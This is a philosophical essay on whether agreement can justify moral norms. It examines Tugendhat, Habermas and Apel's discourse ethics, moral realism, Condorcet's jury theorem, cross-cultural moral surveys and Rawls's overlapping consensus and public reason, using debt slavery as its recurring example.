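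The famine loan suggests that Tugendhat was partly right, since the debtor had sufficient reason to accept, yet few people would say that this made the terms right. But comparing the strength of motives doesn't explain what was wrong with the terms. Because the alternative was starving, the debtor's motive to accept was overwhelming, and far stronger than the creditor's motive to lend. It looks weak only when compared with the motive he would have had to take a loan at 10 per cent. How strong the motive looks depends on what we compare the terms with, so Rosenthal is right that one would have to specify the starting point and the alternatives before talking about voluntary acceptance.

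Tugendhat saw the difficulty, but Rosenthal finds his response oddly brief. In one of the 1997 texts, Tugendhat says that people's interests must be "understood equally", because otherwise no single justification could hold for all, and he refers approvingly to Rawls's original position. That would help, since a landowner who didn't know whether he would own any land would have the same reasons as everyone else. But a real landowner does know, and Rosenthal asks why he should care what he would choose in a fictional situation. The question is fair, because Tugendhat set out to justify morality to people as they are and had left out the original position when he borrowed Rawls's definition of a good person.

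The 2001 essay has a version that is easier to defend. In it, each person needs only enough reason to join, meaning that joining is better for him than staying out. Once he has joined, everyone's interests have equal weight. The landowner can then accept a tax he would rather not pay, and it doesn't matter that the tenant likes it more. Tugendhat admits that someone who thought himself all-powerful wouldn't join, and that nothing in the concept of morality requires equal weight. He says we have to understand morality this way "if we want symmetry", meaning relationships in which nobody counts for more than anyone else. His justification goes no further than the choice between symmetry and its alternative, power.

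This answers Rosenthal's objection about property but only partly satisfies the critic of 1993, because the equality now comes from a wish to live in a certain way rather than from interests people already had. According to Bonet-Sánchez, Tugendhat conceded in a 2006 essay that he had not sufficiently justified equality as his basic standard and that his argument might be circular. He had used equality to decide what counts as a justification, and then presented an egalitarian morality as the result.

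In the same essay, Tugendhat tried to base his account on how people act together. Two people who want to get a heavy boat down to the water have to coordinate their wills. At one extreme, one of them gives the orders and makes the other obey. At the other, they decide together. Tugendhat maintained that this simply describes cooperation, and that the choice between morality and power arises from it. Bonet-Sánchez suspects him of inferring how people ought to act from how they do act. The description does make the choice less arbitrary, since anyone who works with others has to face it in some form. But it doesn't give the stronger person a reason not to simply give the orders.

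## The right as what all would accept in free discussion

The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that anyone who argues has already accepted rules that put him on equal terms with the people he is arguing with. A strong person who simply gives orders doesn't have to justify them, but once he claims that they are right and is ready to defend the claim, he has begun to argue. From the early 1970s, Apel and Habermas built a moral theory, discourse ethics, on this idea. A discourse, in their sense, is an argument held in free and open dialogue. A practical discourse is one about what to do, and above all about norms.

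Habermas (2009) recalls in *Diskursethik* that he came to the theory through a sociological question about what keeps a system of rules stable. He did not think that shared interests and threats of punishment could do so for long. He thought the people who live under the rules must also believe that they are rightly in force. But this belief can come from illusion, habit or hidden force, so the fact that people accept a rule does not show that it deserves acceptance. He concluded that we can know a norm deserves acceptance only if it would win everyone's considered assent in a rational discourse.

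### The two principles

Habermas's basic principle, which he calls the discourse principle (D), is that a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse" (*Communicative Ethics*, 1998). The law on debt slavery concerns the people already enslaved under it and the debtors' children, as well as the citizens. Only the citizens voted, so their unanimity doesn't show that the law meets this condition.

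The word "could" makes this an idealised agreement, and the agreement has to be more than a bargain. Habermas distinguishes an agreement people reach because they are convinced the norm is right from a contract that each accepts from his own point of view. The famine loan was such a contract.

D leaves open how people could come to agree on a norm, so Habermas added a rule for arguing about norms, the universalisation principle (U). Under U, a norm is valid if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm would have for each person's interests and values.

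U concerns what happens when people generally follow a rule, so a kind creditor can't defend the law that lets creditors seize people for debt by saying he would never use it. The direct consequence of the law is that defaulters lose their freedom. As side effects, families lose the person who fed them and poor farmers become afraid to borrow seed. A fair discussion also has to include a point in the law's favour, which is that lenders may charge less interest because the borrower's own body secures the loan.

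Habermas mentions values as well as interests so that nobody can dismiss how a person or group sees the world. A debtor may mind the labour less than being unable to tend his ancestors' graves, and creditors who care nothing for graves must still take this into account. Accepting a norm "jointly" means that everyone considers it from everyone else's point of view and is willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. A creditor who calls every defaulter a thief may have to stop once he learns that a debtor defaulted because the harvest failed.

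The original 1983 version, which Habermas quotes in his later introduction, adds in brackets that everyone must be able to prefer the norm's effects to those of the alternatives. A farmer might accept debt slavery if nobody would otherwise lend to him, but not if lenders could take a share of the next harvest instead. The 1998 wording omits this clause, which is a pity, since it at least requires people to say what they are comparing a rule with. Rosenthal found that requirement missing in Tugendhat.

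Kettner, in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, points out that the discourse principle (D) can be read as a theory of what validity is or as a rule for deciding which norms to recognise. On the first reading, a norm is right because people could agree to it, while on the second, their possible agreement is only a test of whether it is right. Many disagreements about discourse ethics arise because its defenders want D to be both.

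### From the rules of argument to an equal say

A slave owner could reply that U merely expresses the outlook of people who already believe in equality. Habermas took this suspicion seriously, including the charge that U reflects European prejudices. In 1973 he thought he could do without a separate moral principle, but he later admitted that this had hidden the need to justify one. In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he tried to do so by starting from what people presuppose when they argue.

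Suppose a citizen says, "We convinced the debtors that the law is right by locking them out of the assembly." The sentence is flawed because locking people out may silence them but is not a way of convincing them. Apel and Habermas use the term "performative self-contradiction" for a claim that conflicts with what the speaker must presuppose in order to make it. Someone who argues that reasons never count for anything also contradicts himself in this way, because he is offering a reason.

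Habermas says that people who argue in earnest presuppose four things. As in his idealised agreement, they presuppose that everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute and that only the better reasons, not coercion, lead people to say yes or no. They also presuppose that nobody may exclude a person who could make a relevant contribution, and that participants must mean what they say. Arguments rarely meet these conditions in practice, but Habermas argues that if we learned that a result came about through threats or lies, we would no longer regard it as a result of the argument.

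The derivation of U starts with a citizen who claims that the law on debt slavery is right and sets out to justify it. By arguing, he accepts that the slaves and debtors may speak and object on the same terms as he does. He can't win them over by saying that the law makes creditors rich, since that gives them no reason to accept it. When everyone can speak and refuse, and deception and coercion are ruled out, only reasons that give equal weight to each person's interests and values can win general agreement. So anyone who argues, and who knows what it means to justify a norm, has implicitly accepted U.

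Apel wanted a stronger result, which he called ultimate justification. In Kettner's account, a claim has this status if nobody can argue against it without a performative self-contradiction and any attempt to deduce it from something else would already assume it. The claim that reasons count is a fair example, because anyone who argues against it or tries to prove it already relies on it. Apel thought the moral duties of people in discussion had the same status.

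Habermas did not think anyone could prove that the presuppositions of argument are necessary in this way. He thought a philosopher could only show objectors that they rely on what they deny, and add that human beings have no other practice that could replace argument. He assumed that argument exists in every culture, at least informally. Schelkshorn, in *Dialogische Vernunft und die Grundlagen interkultureller Ethik*, gives an example from the ancient Chinese state of Zheng, where the citizens discussed their rulers' merits and faults every evening. The minister Zichan said that forbidding this would be like damming a river.

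This supports the claim that argument is widespread, but the derivation also needs people who argue to presuppose that nobody may be left out. Ancient Athenians argued constantly about politics while excluding their slaves. Habermas could say that they fell short of their own presuppositions. The Athenians might have answered that they had never presupposed this, and that only citizens could contribute anything relevant to politics. To show that they were wrong, one would have to argue about who is able to contribute, and the slaves would certainly have had something relevant to say about slavery.

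### Rules for arguing and rules for acting

Around 150 BC, the Buddhist monk Nagasena debated King Menandros. In the passage Schelkshorn quotes, the king asks whether Nagasena will go on debating with him. Nagasena says he will if the king debates as scholars do, but not as kings do. Scholars, he says, refute one another and concede points without getting angry, whereas kings punish people who refute them.

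The most common objection to discourse ethics is that the rules of argument bind people only while they argue. Menandros, for example, could have kept to the scholars' rules all evening and gone back to ruling as a king in the morning. Schelkshorn accepts that a claim to truth involves norms such as non-violence and equal standing, because someone who says that a statement is true says that everyone ought to accept it. But he thinks Apel commits a fallacy by treating these norms of discussion as morality itself.

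In Plato's *Meno*, for example, Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the area of a square, takes every answer seriously and lets the boy correct himself. Nobody bullies the boy, and he agrees only to what he can see for himself. At the end of the lesson he still belongs to Meno. Meno would be inconsistent if he dismissed a correct proof because it came from a slave, but it is hard to see how he would contradict himself by accepting the proof and still keeping the boy as a slave.

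Habermas concedes most of this. In the 1998 text he says the rules of argument are not moral duties. Letting everyone into a discussion doesn't mean the same norms of action bind everyone, and the ban on coercion applies only to the exchange of arguments, not to people's relations outside it. The moral obligation comes from the norms people discuss. The creditor must leave the debtor free because a law allowing debt slavery could not win everyone's acceptance in a discussion that included the debtor. Letting the debtor speak does not by itself give the creditor that duty.

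This is a good reply to the objection as it stands, and it also helps Habermas against the charge of circularity, since his rules of argument don't already assume moral equality. But Menandros can still decline to discuss his laws at all. Habermas starts with people who want to settle their conflicts by talking, and not by violence or even compromise, and the king may not want to. Even if he did take part and lost the argument, he might not act on the result. Habermas admits that there is "no direct route" from a consensus in discussion to action. If we know what is right, we know there are no good reasons for acting otherwise, but other motives may still prevail.

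Apel held that anyone who claims truth for their thoughts, even when thinking alone, has already recognised duties towards all possible partners in discussion. Menandros can't stop thinking when the debate is over, so he would still have these duties while deciding whom to punish. But thinking seriously about whether to punish a critic only commits him to weighing what the critic might say. It takes a further argument to show that he mustn't punish him.

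Apel saw a different difficulty in acting on the rules of discussion. According to Kettner, he thought U would be unobjectionable only in a world where people normally settled moral disputes by discourse. People in the ancient city don't settle them that way, and a slave who told his owner the truth about a planned escape would only be whipped. Apel therefore wanted to add to the principle to deal with such conditions. He also objected when Habermas began to describe the discourse principle as morally neutral, and by 1998 he thought their common project was breaking up.

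By 2009 Habermas thought his 1983 essay had neglected what morality is for. People become individuals only through their relations with others, so they can be injured in those relations and need protection. He also stressed that discussion makes people take one another's perspective. This gives the king a better reason to care about what happens outside the debate, because the people he debates with are also people he can humiliate or enslave. But this reason depends on human vulnerability and does not follow from the rules of argument alone.

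### The mother and her children

Tugendhat agreed with Habermas that a norm is justified when it is equally good for everyone. They disagreed about whether people have to find this out together. In the third of his three lectures on ethics, Tugendhat begins by observing that we use language to think as well as to communicate. A chemist checking whether a diamond consists of carbon follows the same rules alone as she would in a team. If several chemists agree, it is because they have all applied those rules. Like Ferber, Tugendhat therefore treats agreement as a result and not as the criterion.

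Habermas says that only an agreement based on arguments counts. Tugendhat replies that in that case the arguments, not the agreement, justify the claim. Habermas's rules for free discussion don't change this. They only prevent disturbances that arise when several people reason together, such as interruption and intimidation, so someone thinking alone doesn't need them.

Tugendhat admits that norms are a special case. To find out whether a norm is justified, I have to ask whether I could agree to everyone's following it and whether everyone else could too, so agreement is part of the question. But I can ask that question by myself. And if we discuss it together, our agreement counts only if we each give the others' interests the same standing as our own. Tugendhat concludes that participants must bring impartiality to the discussion and can't get it from the discussion itself.

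If everyone must agree, an enslaved debtor can block the law that keeps him enslaved, but a creditor can also block its repeal. To decide in the debtor's favour, we have to say that the creditor's refusal doesn't count because it rests only on his own advantage. That is plausible, but it relies on a standard of impartiality that the right to speak and object doesn't provide alone.

Tugendhat then asks what a real discussion could add if everyone in it must already be impartial. It could supply first-hand information about people's interests. To test whether it could add anything more, he imagines children in a family who have a moral problem. Their mother lets each child explain what he or she wants, then weighs their interests herself and decides as a benevolent and impartial observer.

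Tugendhat thinks that, unless the children are very small, the mother was wrong to treat people who could decide for themselves as if they couldn't. He finds no fault with her reasoning, and he says that her solution was probably better justified than one the children would have reached themselves. He derives the norm she violated from the principle of equal justifiability. He assumes that no reasonable person would agree to let others decide what is good for her, even if they knew better, because people would rather risk being mistaken. Since we all want to decide for ourselves, we must let one another do so, and everyone concerned by a law must therefore take part in deciding on it.

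Suppose a king hears creditors, debtors and slaves in turn and then forbids debt slavery. On Tugendhat's view, his law may be exactly right, but he still wrongs his subjects, including those it frees, by making it alone. The demand that they all take part concerns their share in power, not the nature of moral reasoning, which the king could do by himself. Tugendhat says that we need actual communication for an act of will, not for an act of knowledge. We hope people will decide for good reasons, but we may not set their decision aside if they don't.

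He thinks justification itself is communicative at one point, when people who no longer share a religion or tradition have to give one another reasons for entering a common system of norms at all. They are then justifying a common practice, which he denies is a claim to truth.

### Validity and acceptance

Habermas answered the lectures in his 1983 essay, before they appeared in the 1984 book. *La ética del discurso y las nuevas filosofías del sujeto* (Sánchez Limiñana, 2022) describes the exchange. For Habermas, a norm regulates what people do together, so everyone affected must be able to convince himself, in a real argument with the others, that it is equally good for all. Reflecting alone and then voting isn't enough. He complained that Tugendhat treated such discussion as a way of forming a common will, and so reduced impartiality to a balance of power. Giving everyone the same chance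 to press their own interests, he argued, doesn't produce an impartial judgement about those interests. According to Habermas, Tugendhat could therefore no longer distinguish a norm's validity from its acceptance in society, or a justified norm from an unjustified one.

The mother's case is evidence against the charge that Tugendhat confuses validity with acceptance. If he did, he couldn't say that her solution was probably better justified than whatever the children would have accepted. He separates the question of what is equally good for everyone from the question of who may decide, and appeals to the will only to answer the second.

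Habermas has a stronger case where Tugendhat discusses law. Tugendhat says laws are morally justified only if they came into force with the consent of everyone concerned. If the slaves got the vote and everyone, slaves included, voted from long habit to keep debt slavery, the law would have everyone's consent but would not be equally good for all. Tugendhat says we have no right to disregard such a decision merely because it wasn't rational. He doesn't explain what a judge who sees the mistake should do when a creditor brings a debtor to court.

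Habermas leaves open whether people must actually agree or only be able to. In the 1983 version of his discourse principle, as Sánchez Limiñana quotes it, those affected must reach agreement or be able to reach it. If it is enough that they could agree, the ban on debt slavery was right before anyone discussed it, and a real discussion only helps people find this out. If they must actually agree, the ban was not yet right while the slaves were excluded from the assembly, which is hard to believe. Habermas later wrote that agreement helps to make a norm valid but only indicates that a factual statement is true. His principle still contains the word "could", however.

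Habermas does have a good argument for discussing norms with the people they affect. He thought that Kant had relied too much on each person's ability to imagine himself in everyone else's place, which works only when people live and think in similar ways. A creditor who imagines being enslaved may think of the hard work and never of the graves. The king could learn about the graves by asking, but he would still decide on his own how much they mattered, and the debtor couldn't correct him. Including the people affected therefore makes a sound judgement more likely. But this isn't enough to answer Tugendhat, who never denied that other people can point out our mistakes.

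In his 1993 lectures, Tugendhat added that Habermas had confused morality with politics. Citizens should make their laws together, usually by majority, because unanimity is rarely possible. But he called it absurd to settle concrete moral questions by a real discussion among those affected, since they are inevitably partial. If a juror wonders whether to report a colleague who took a bribe, she may do well to ask a friend, but she would hardly ask the colleague and the violinist who paid him. She should consider how a report would affect them both, but she doesn't need their agreement.

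Habermas accuses Tugendhat of failing to separate validity from acceptance. Sánchez Limiñana sides with Tugendhat and argues that discourse ethics has this fault instead, because it leaves no room for an individual who rejects what everyone else has agreed on. This is fair only if Habermas means actual agreement. Someone who opposes debt slavery when everyone else in the assembly supports it can say that nobody would have accepted the law in a free discussion that included the slaves, and the discourse principle then supports her position against all the others.

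Tugendhat's case for taking part rests on his assumption that reasonable people would rather make their own mistakes than have someone wiser decide for them. That is probably true of most people in most of their own affairs. But a debtor could reasonably prefer to let the king decide if the king would free him tomorrow and an assembly might free him in ten years.

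## Agreement as evidence of a truth that does not depend on it

A debtor may prefer the king to the assembly simply because the king would free him. But he may also think the king is right about debt slavery and the assembly is wrong, however many citizens voted to keep it. Moral realists hold that he could be correct about this in the same way he could be correct about the harvest.

Sprigge (1988) points out in *The Rational Foundations of Ethics* that an objective truth can be about a state of mind. For example, it is objectively true that a whipped slave is in pain, even if his owner denies it. Sprigge treats two other questions as separate: whether we have a rational method for settling moral questions, and whether everyone who used that method well would agree. A realist can therefore believe in moral truths without expecting people to agree about them.

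### Aristotle and the reformer

Slavery is the obvious example of a widely shared moral mistake. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019), Aristotle argued that if some people can't direct their own lives by reason, it is just for people who reason well to own them, and even good for the people owned. He often put this hypothetically, but in the translation that Classical Wisdom reprints, he concludes that such people clearly exist and that slavery is "both expedient and right" for them. Shortly before, he says that everyone would accept the distinction if superior people looked as different from the rest as statues of gods do, but that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. So he had no visible mark to tell a natural slave from anyone else. Free men who agreed with him had grown up among slaves and lived off their work, so they would probably have agreed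 whether or not he was right.

Greek slavery is a complicated example because some people objected to it even then. Aristotle reports in *Politics* that many jurists rejected the custom that prisoners of war belong to the victors, because they detested the idea that superior strength gives one man a right to own another. According to 1000-Word Philosophy, other critics thought that only law makes one person a slave and another free. Nobody had asked the slaves whether they agreed, either. Someone who thinks that the agreement of everyone concerned is what makes something right can therefore condemn Greek slavery without being a realist.

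To test that view, suppose that in another city the slaves agree too, because each has been taught from childhood that he is a slave by nature and sincerely believes it. Everyone now agrees, but owning these people seems no less wrong. It may even be worse, since their owners have also taken away their ability to object. A defender of agreement would have to appeal to what the slaves would say if they were free and well informed.

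Suppose that one woman in this city says that slavery is wrong. If "wrong" meant "condemned by everyone here", her statement would be false, and she could find that out by asking her neighbours. She also seems to mean more than that people will one day condemn slavery, since a merchant could predict that without any moral view, because he expects hired labour to become cheaper than slaves. And if she learned that the city would keep slaves for ever, she might despair, but she would have no reason to take back what she had said. Ferber similarly says of truth in general that even the final agreement of all researchers could be "the ultimate error".

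This is a strong argument about what the reformer means, but it doesn't show that there is any fact for her to be right about. A sceptic could accept that she is claiming more than agreement and reply that no such claim is ever true. The realist can answer that we are surer that the contented slave is wronged than we are of any theory on which nothing is wrong with owning him. This is a fair answer, although people who grew up long after abolition would feel sure of this whether or not there was such a fact.

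### Twelve judges and one teacher

Realists can still treat agreement as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how people came to agree. Suppose twelve judges consider whether a law is unjust, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right whichever answer is correct. Each judge is then 60 per cent likely to call the law unjust if it is, and 40 per cent likely to call it unjust if it is not. One judge's verdict of "unjust" therefore multiplies the odds that the law is unjust by 60/40, or 1.5.

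If a second judge independently reaches the same verdict, the odds rise by another factor of 1.5. Twelve such verdicts multiply the odds by 1.5^12, or about 130. Someone who had given the law only a 1 per cent chance of being unjust should now think it slightly more likely to be unjust than not. But if all twelve judges studied under one teacher and are repeating his opinion, their verdicts count as only one, and the factor is 1.5.

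| How the judges reach a unanimous verdict | Odds multiply by | Chance that they are right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 130 | 99% |
| In three groups of four, each repeating its own teacher's view | 3.4 | 77% |
| All repeating one teacher's view | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independently, except for a 1% chance that a shared prejudice dictates this verdict to all of them | 1.2 | 55% |

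In the last row, even a 1 per cent chance of prejudice matters, because judges who are right only 60 per cent of the time seldom all agree. If they judged independently, all twelve would condemn an unjust law only about once in 460 cases. A prejudice that makes them all condemn a law once in 100 cases, whether or not it is unjust, is a more likely explanation of their unanimity. When mediocre judges are unanimous on a hard question, we should therefore suspect that something other than the truth made them agree.

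### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the best-known result about independent judgements in 1785. It concerns majorities, so it doesn't require a consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

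If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Adding voters therefore makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Citizens who profit from slavery, for example, may well be wrong about slavery.

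A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent, because shared influences can still lead them to the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and even the heat in the room. Considering only cases in which these influences are the same might restore independence, but in some of those cases, such as when an honest-looking witness is lying, most voters will be wrong. Securing independence this way then conflicts with the condition that each voter is usually right.

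A later version of the theorem allows for citizens sharing evidence and upbringing, and its conclusion is more modest. Suppose these influences point towards the right answer on 70 per cent of questions and away from it on the other 30. As the assembly grows, its majority's accuracy will level off at about 70 per cent.

People who discuss a question become less independent of one another, but they also learn things they didn't know, as a creditor might learn about the graves the debtor tends. According to the encyclopedia, discussion usually improves judgements, though it can also spread misleading evidence or let a bad leader sway the whole group. This gives Habermas some support, provided the participants did not all start with the same sources.

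All these results require a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes, what they say to one another or how they vote. Someone who thinks the assembly's vote makes a law right therefore can't use Condorcet's theorem to show that the assembly is likely to get it right. But the theorem doesn't require moral realism. An agreement can supply the correct answer if it was made before the group decided. For example, if a music competition's rules forbid players to use a score, the jurors can be right or wrong about whether a finalist broke that rule, even though people made it.

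Agreement is the strongest evidence when it is hard to explain except by the truth of what people agree on. If a debtor condemns debt slavery, we learn little, because he would probably condemn it whether or not it was wrong. A creditor who condemns it is speaking against his own interest. If a foreigner brought up under different customs agrees with him, their agreement is better evidence than the assembly's unanimity.

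### Sixty societies

People in distant societies judge more independently of one another than citizens of one city do. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used descriptions of 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' reports to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property.

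Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. Of the 962 cases in which a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, 961 presented it as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies and help for family in 47, but the fair division of disputed goods appeared in only nine.

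This is good evidence against the view that moral codes have nothing in common, but the score of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it appears. The coders counted any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. They also disagreed at first about fairness. All three found it in 22 paragraphs, the two researchers found it in another 37, and the third coder, who counted sharing in general as fairness, found it in another 148. They then discussed such differences until they agreed completely, so their final agreement adds little evidence that the coding was right.

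Curry and colleagues chose their sample to limit the influence of societies on one another, but they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that research based on coded reports like these suffers from systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with the seven behaviours. They again found most of the values in most societies, with only small differences between regions. But counting words can't distinguish praise for helping one's family from criticism of it, and it produces many false positives. In a set of paragraphs that people had already coded, the coders had found 138 that concerned family values. The computer picked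 out 579, of which only 110 were correct. This study also shares an archive, a theory and an author with the first, so it confirms the result less strongly than a separate team with different sources would have.

Alfano and colleagues also report apparent exceptions. The !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and admire healers instead of warriors. Some Pashtun communities encourage children to steal as a sign of self-reliance.

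Even where the agreement is real, it is very general. In a comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. The philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius told sons not to report a father who stole a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told them to follow what is right rather than their father.

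The same is true of property. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A slave owner could endorse all seven values. He might provide for his family, keep his word to other owners, defer to the magistrates and expect everyone to respect his property, including the people he owned.

### Agreement from shared needs

Curry and colleagues explain the agreement without mentioning moral truth. People everywhere have to raise children, share food and avoid fighting over land, and natural selection and human invention have produced similar solutions. If that is right, the 60 societies' judgments are not fully independent, even if the societies had no contact with each other, because they all faced the same problems.

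Agreement is weaker evidence if people would have agreed whether or not their judgements were true. Our ancestors benefited from seeing cliffs because there were real cliffs to fall off, so real cliffs are part of the explanation of why we can see them. But the fact that loyal groups did better may be enough to explain why people praise loyalty, whether or not loyalty is good. If people would have praised it just as much had it not been good, their agreement doesn't change the odds that it is good.

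A realist can reply that what is right may depend partly on what people need. If keeping promises is right partly because people live better when they can rely on one another, the needs that led people to value promises also help make keeping them right. This is plausible for promises, though it assumes we already know that people's welfare matters.

It helps less with slave owners who join forces to catch a runaway. Curry and colleagues say that people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally rob a bank together. The owners' hunt is like the robbery only if the owners ought to be cooperating with the slaves too, which is the moral question we started with.

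### How anyone could detect a moral truth

Someone who thinks agreement is our only guide to right and wrong can ask the realist how anyone would find a moral truth that doesn't depend on agreement. We can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, but we seem able to check a person's sense of right and wrong only against other moral judgements, our own and other people's.

Ferber quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who imagined people looking for gold in a dark room full of treasures, where even someone holding the gold can't be sure he has it. Ferber thinks we lack a satisfactory criterion for truth of any kind, so the difficulty extends beyond morality, though it seems worse there. In another of Ferber's examples, people who believe they have won the jackpot find out whether they are right when the cheque arrives, but no comparable event would show an assembly that it was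 wrong about slavery.

Some philosophers appeal to rational insight. As Sprigge sets out the argument, even a simple deduction requires us to see that one thing must be true if another is. If we can see that, perhaps we can also see that it is wrong to cause others pain for our own enjoyment. The example is persuasive, but nearly everyone already accepts it. Aristotle may have found it just as evident that some people are slaves by nature, and philosophers who trust their insight still disagree with one another. To show that our insight is better than Aristotle's, we have to give reasons that other people can assess.

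We can test part of Aristotle's view by observation. An owner could let his slaves try to direct their own lives and see whether they were able to. But the result wouldn't show whether it is just to own people who can't, when one could look after them without owning them. A realist who denies that it is just can describe what being owned is like, and then has to rely on others to recognise why it matters.

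This is a serious difficulty for realism, and it helps explain why Tugendhat thought that intersubjectivity was the only sense of objective preference left. But it concerns how we could know moral truths, not whether there are any. Jupiter's moons existed before anyone had a telescope to detect them. The comparison is limited, because someone did eventually build a telescope, and it is hard to say what would let us detect moral truths.

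## Agreement as a basis for shared rules, without a claim to truth

People who disagree about whether there are moral truths still have to live under common laws. A realist and a sceptic may never agree on what makes slavery wrong, yet the courts in their country must either return runaway slaves to their owners or refuse. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argues that people in this situation can have legitimate laws, which the state may rightly enforce on everyone, without first settling which moral theory is true.

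He starts from the history of Europe since the Wars of Religion. People in free countries hold conflicting views about God, morality and the purpose of life, and he thinks they always will. A government could keep everyone to a single view only by oppressing those who disagreed. He calls a view comprehensive if it includes ideals of character and of what is valuable in life. Catholicism is comprehensive, and so are the liberal philosophies of Kant and John Stuart Mill. A constitution for a divided society therefore can't rest on either the Catholic faith or Mill's ideal of individuality.

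Rawls proposes to base shared rules on a political conception of justice, a set of principles that applies only to a society's main institutions. He wants to draw these principles from ideas citizens of a democracy already know, and he hopes people with very different comprehensive views can all support them.

### Three reasons for toleration

Suppose three groups support a country's constitution that lets everyone practise any religion or none. The first is a church whose members believe that God accepts only worship offered freely. The second consists of followers of Mill, who think people live well only if they work out their convictions for themselves. Members of the third have no philosophical system, but they think that living on fair terms with others normally outweighs any reason against toleration.

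These groups, which are based on a model from Rawls, have an overlapping consensus. The church may believe that the followers of Mill are damned, but all three groups' beliefs lead to the same principle, much as mathematicians can prove one theorem from different premises.

Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a bargain like a treaty between two hostile states, which each keeps only while breaking it would be against its interests. Suppose a second country has the same constitution, but its citizens are Catholics and Protestants who believe, as both did in the sixteenth century, that a ruler must uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerate one another because neither side could win a war.

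| Group | Why it accepts toleration | What it would do with 80 per cent of the citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Church of free worship | God accepts only free worship | Keep toleration, since forced worship would still be worthless |
| Followers of Mill | People must work out their own convictions | Keep toleration, since this would still apply to the minority |
| Citizens without a system | Fair terms normally matter more than what opposes them | Keep toleration, since the terms would still be fair |
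| Sixteenth-century Catholics or Protestants | Neither side could win a war | Suppress the other faith |

Both countries have the same law, and everyone obeys it. Rawls distinguishes them by asking whether the agreement would survive a change in the balance of power.

His test makes the large assumption that the groups keep their present beliefs. A church that gains control of the schools and the army may decide that its scriptures permit some force. Beliefs can also change in favour of toleration. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) counts Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s among the religions that can support a constitutional democracy.

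A bargain may even grow into an overlapping consensus. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. Rawls suggests that later generations could come to value toleration for what it does for them, without asking how it fits their religion. Most people's moral and religious beliefs are loose enough to allow this. Someone who later notices a conflict between her doctrine and toleration may well adjust the doctrine.

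Rawls deliberately doesn't conclude that a principle is right because groups with such different starting points agree on it, although their agreement looks like fairly good evidence. Claiming that agreement shows a principle is true, or even probably true, would reopen the philosophical dispute he is trying to avoid, so he leaves each citizen to decide whether it is.

### Justifying a law to people who disagree

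The general principle behind this position is public justification. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states it, a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Unlike Tugendhat, philosophers who hold this principle don't require everyone's reasons to be equally strong. They usually rely on idealised rather than actual agreement, because someone may refuse to endorse a law out of spite or confusion.

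Philosophers in this tradition disagree about whether everyone must have the same reason for accepting a law. Two people who trade apples for bananas have different reasons, and the trade suits them both. If laws work like this, the church's belief about God and the others' belief about individuality can jointly justify toleration. Most of these philosophers, though, want reasons that citizens can share. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls uses both approaches, first working out principles from shared ideas and then leaving each citizen to connect them with her own religion or philosophy.

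A member of parliament who belongs to the church may therefore support toleration because of what God wants, but she owes her fellow citizens a reason that doesn't depend on her faith. She could say that all citizens have an equal claim to follow their consciences. Rawls calls this kind of reasoning public reason. He expects it of judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss the constitution or basic questions of justice, and he wants voters to hold them to it. The duty is moral, not legal, and it doesn't apply to what people say in churches, universities or newspapers.

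Rawls's principle of legitimacy has the same basis. Political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, points out that under this principle a doctrine's truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it to justify a law. The state may not make the church's religion official on the ground that its teachings are true, even if they all are, because followers of Mill can reasonably reject them.

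Criminal courts work in a similar way, because there can be moral reasons not to act on the whole truth. If a jury acquits a guilty man after a fair trial, the verdict is false, but the state still may not take away his vote as it might have after a conviction. Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, recalls another of Rawls's comparisons, in which a judge excludes even accurate evidence if the police obtained it by abusing the defendant, because using it would violate his rights.

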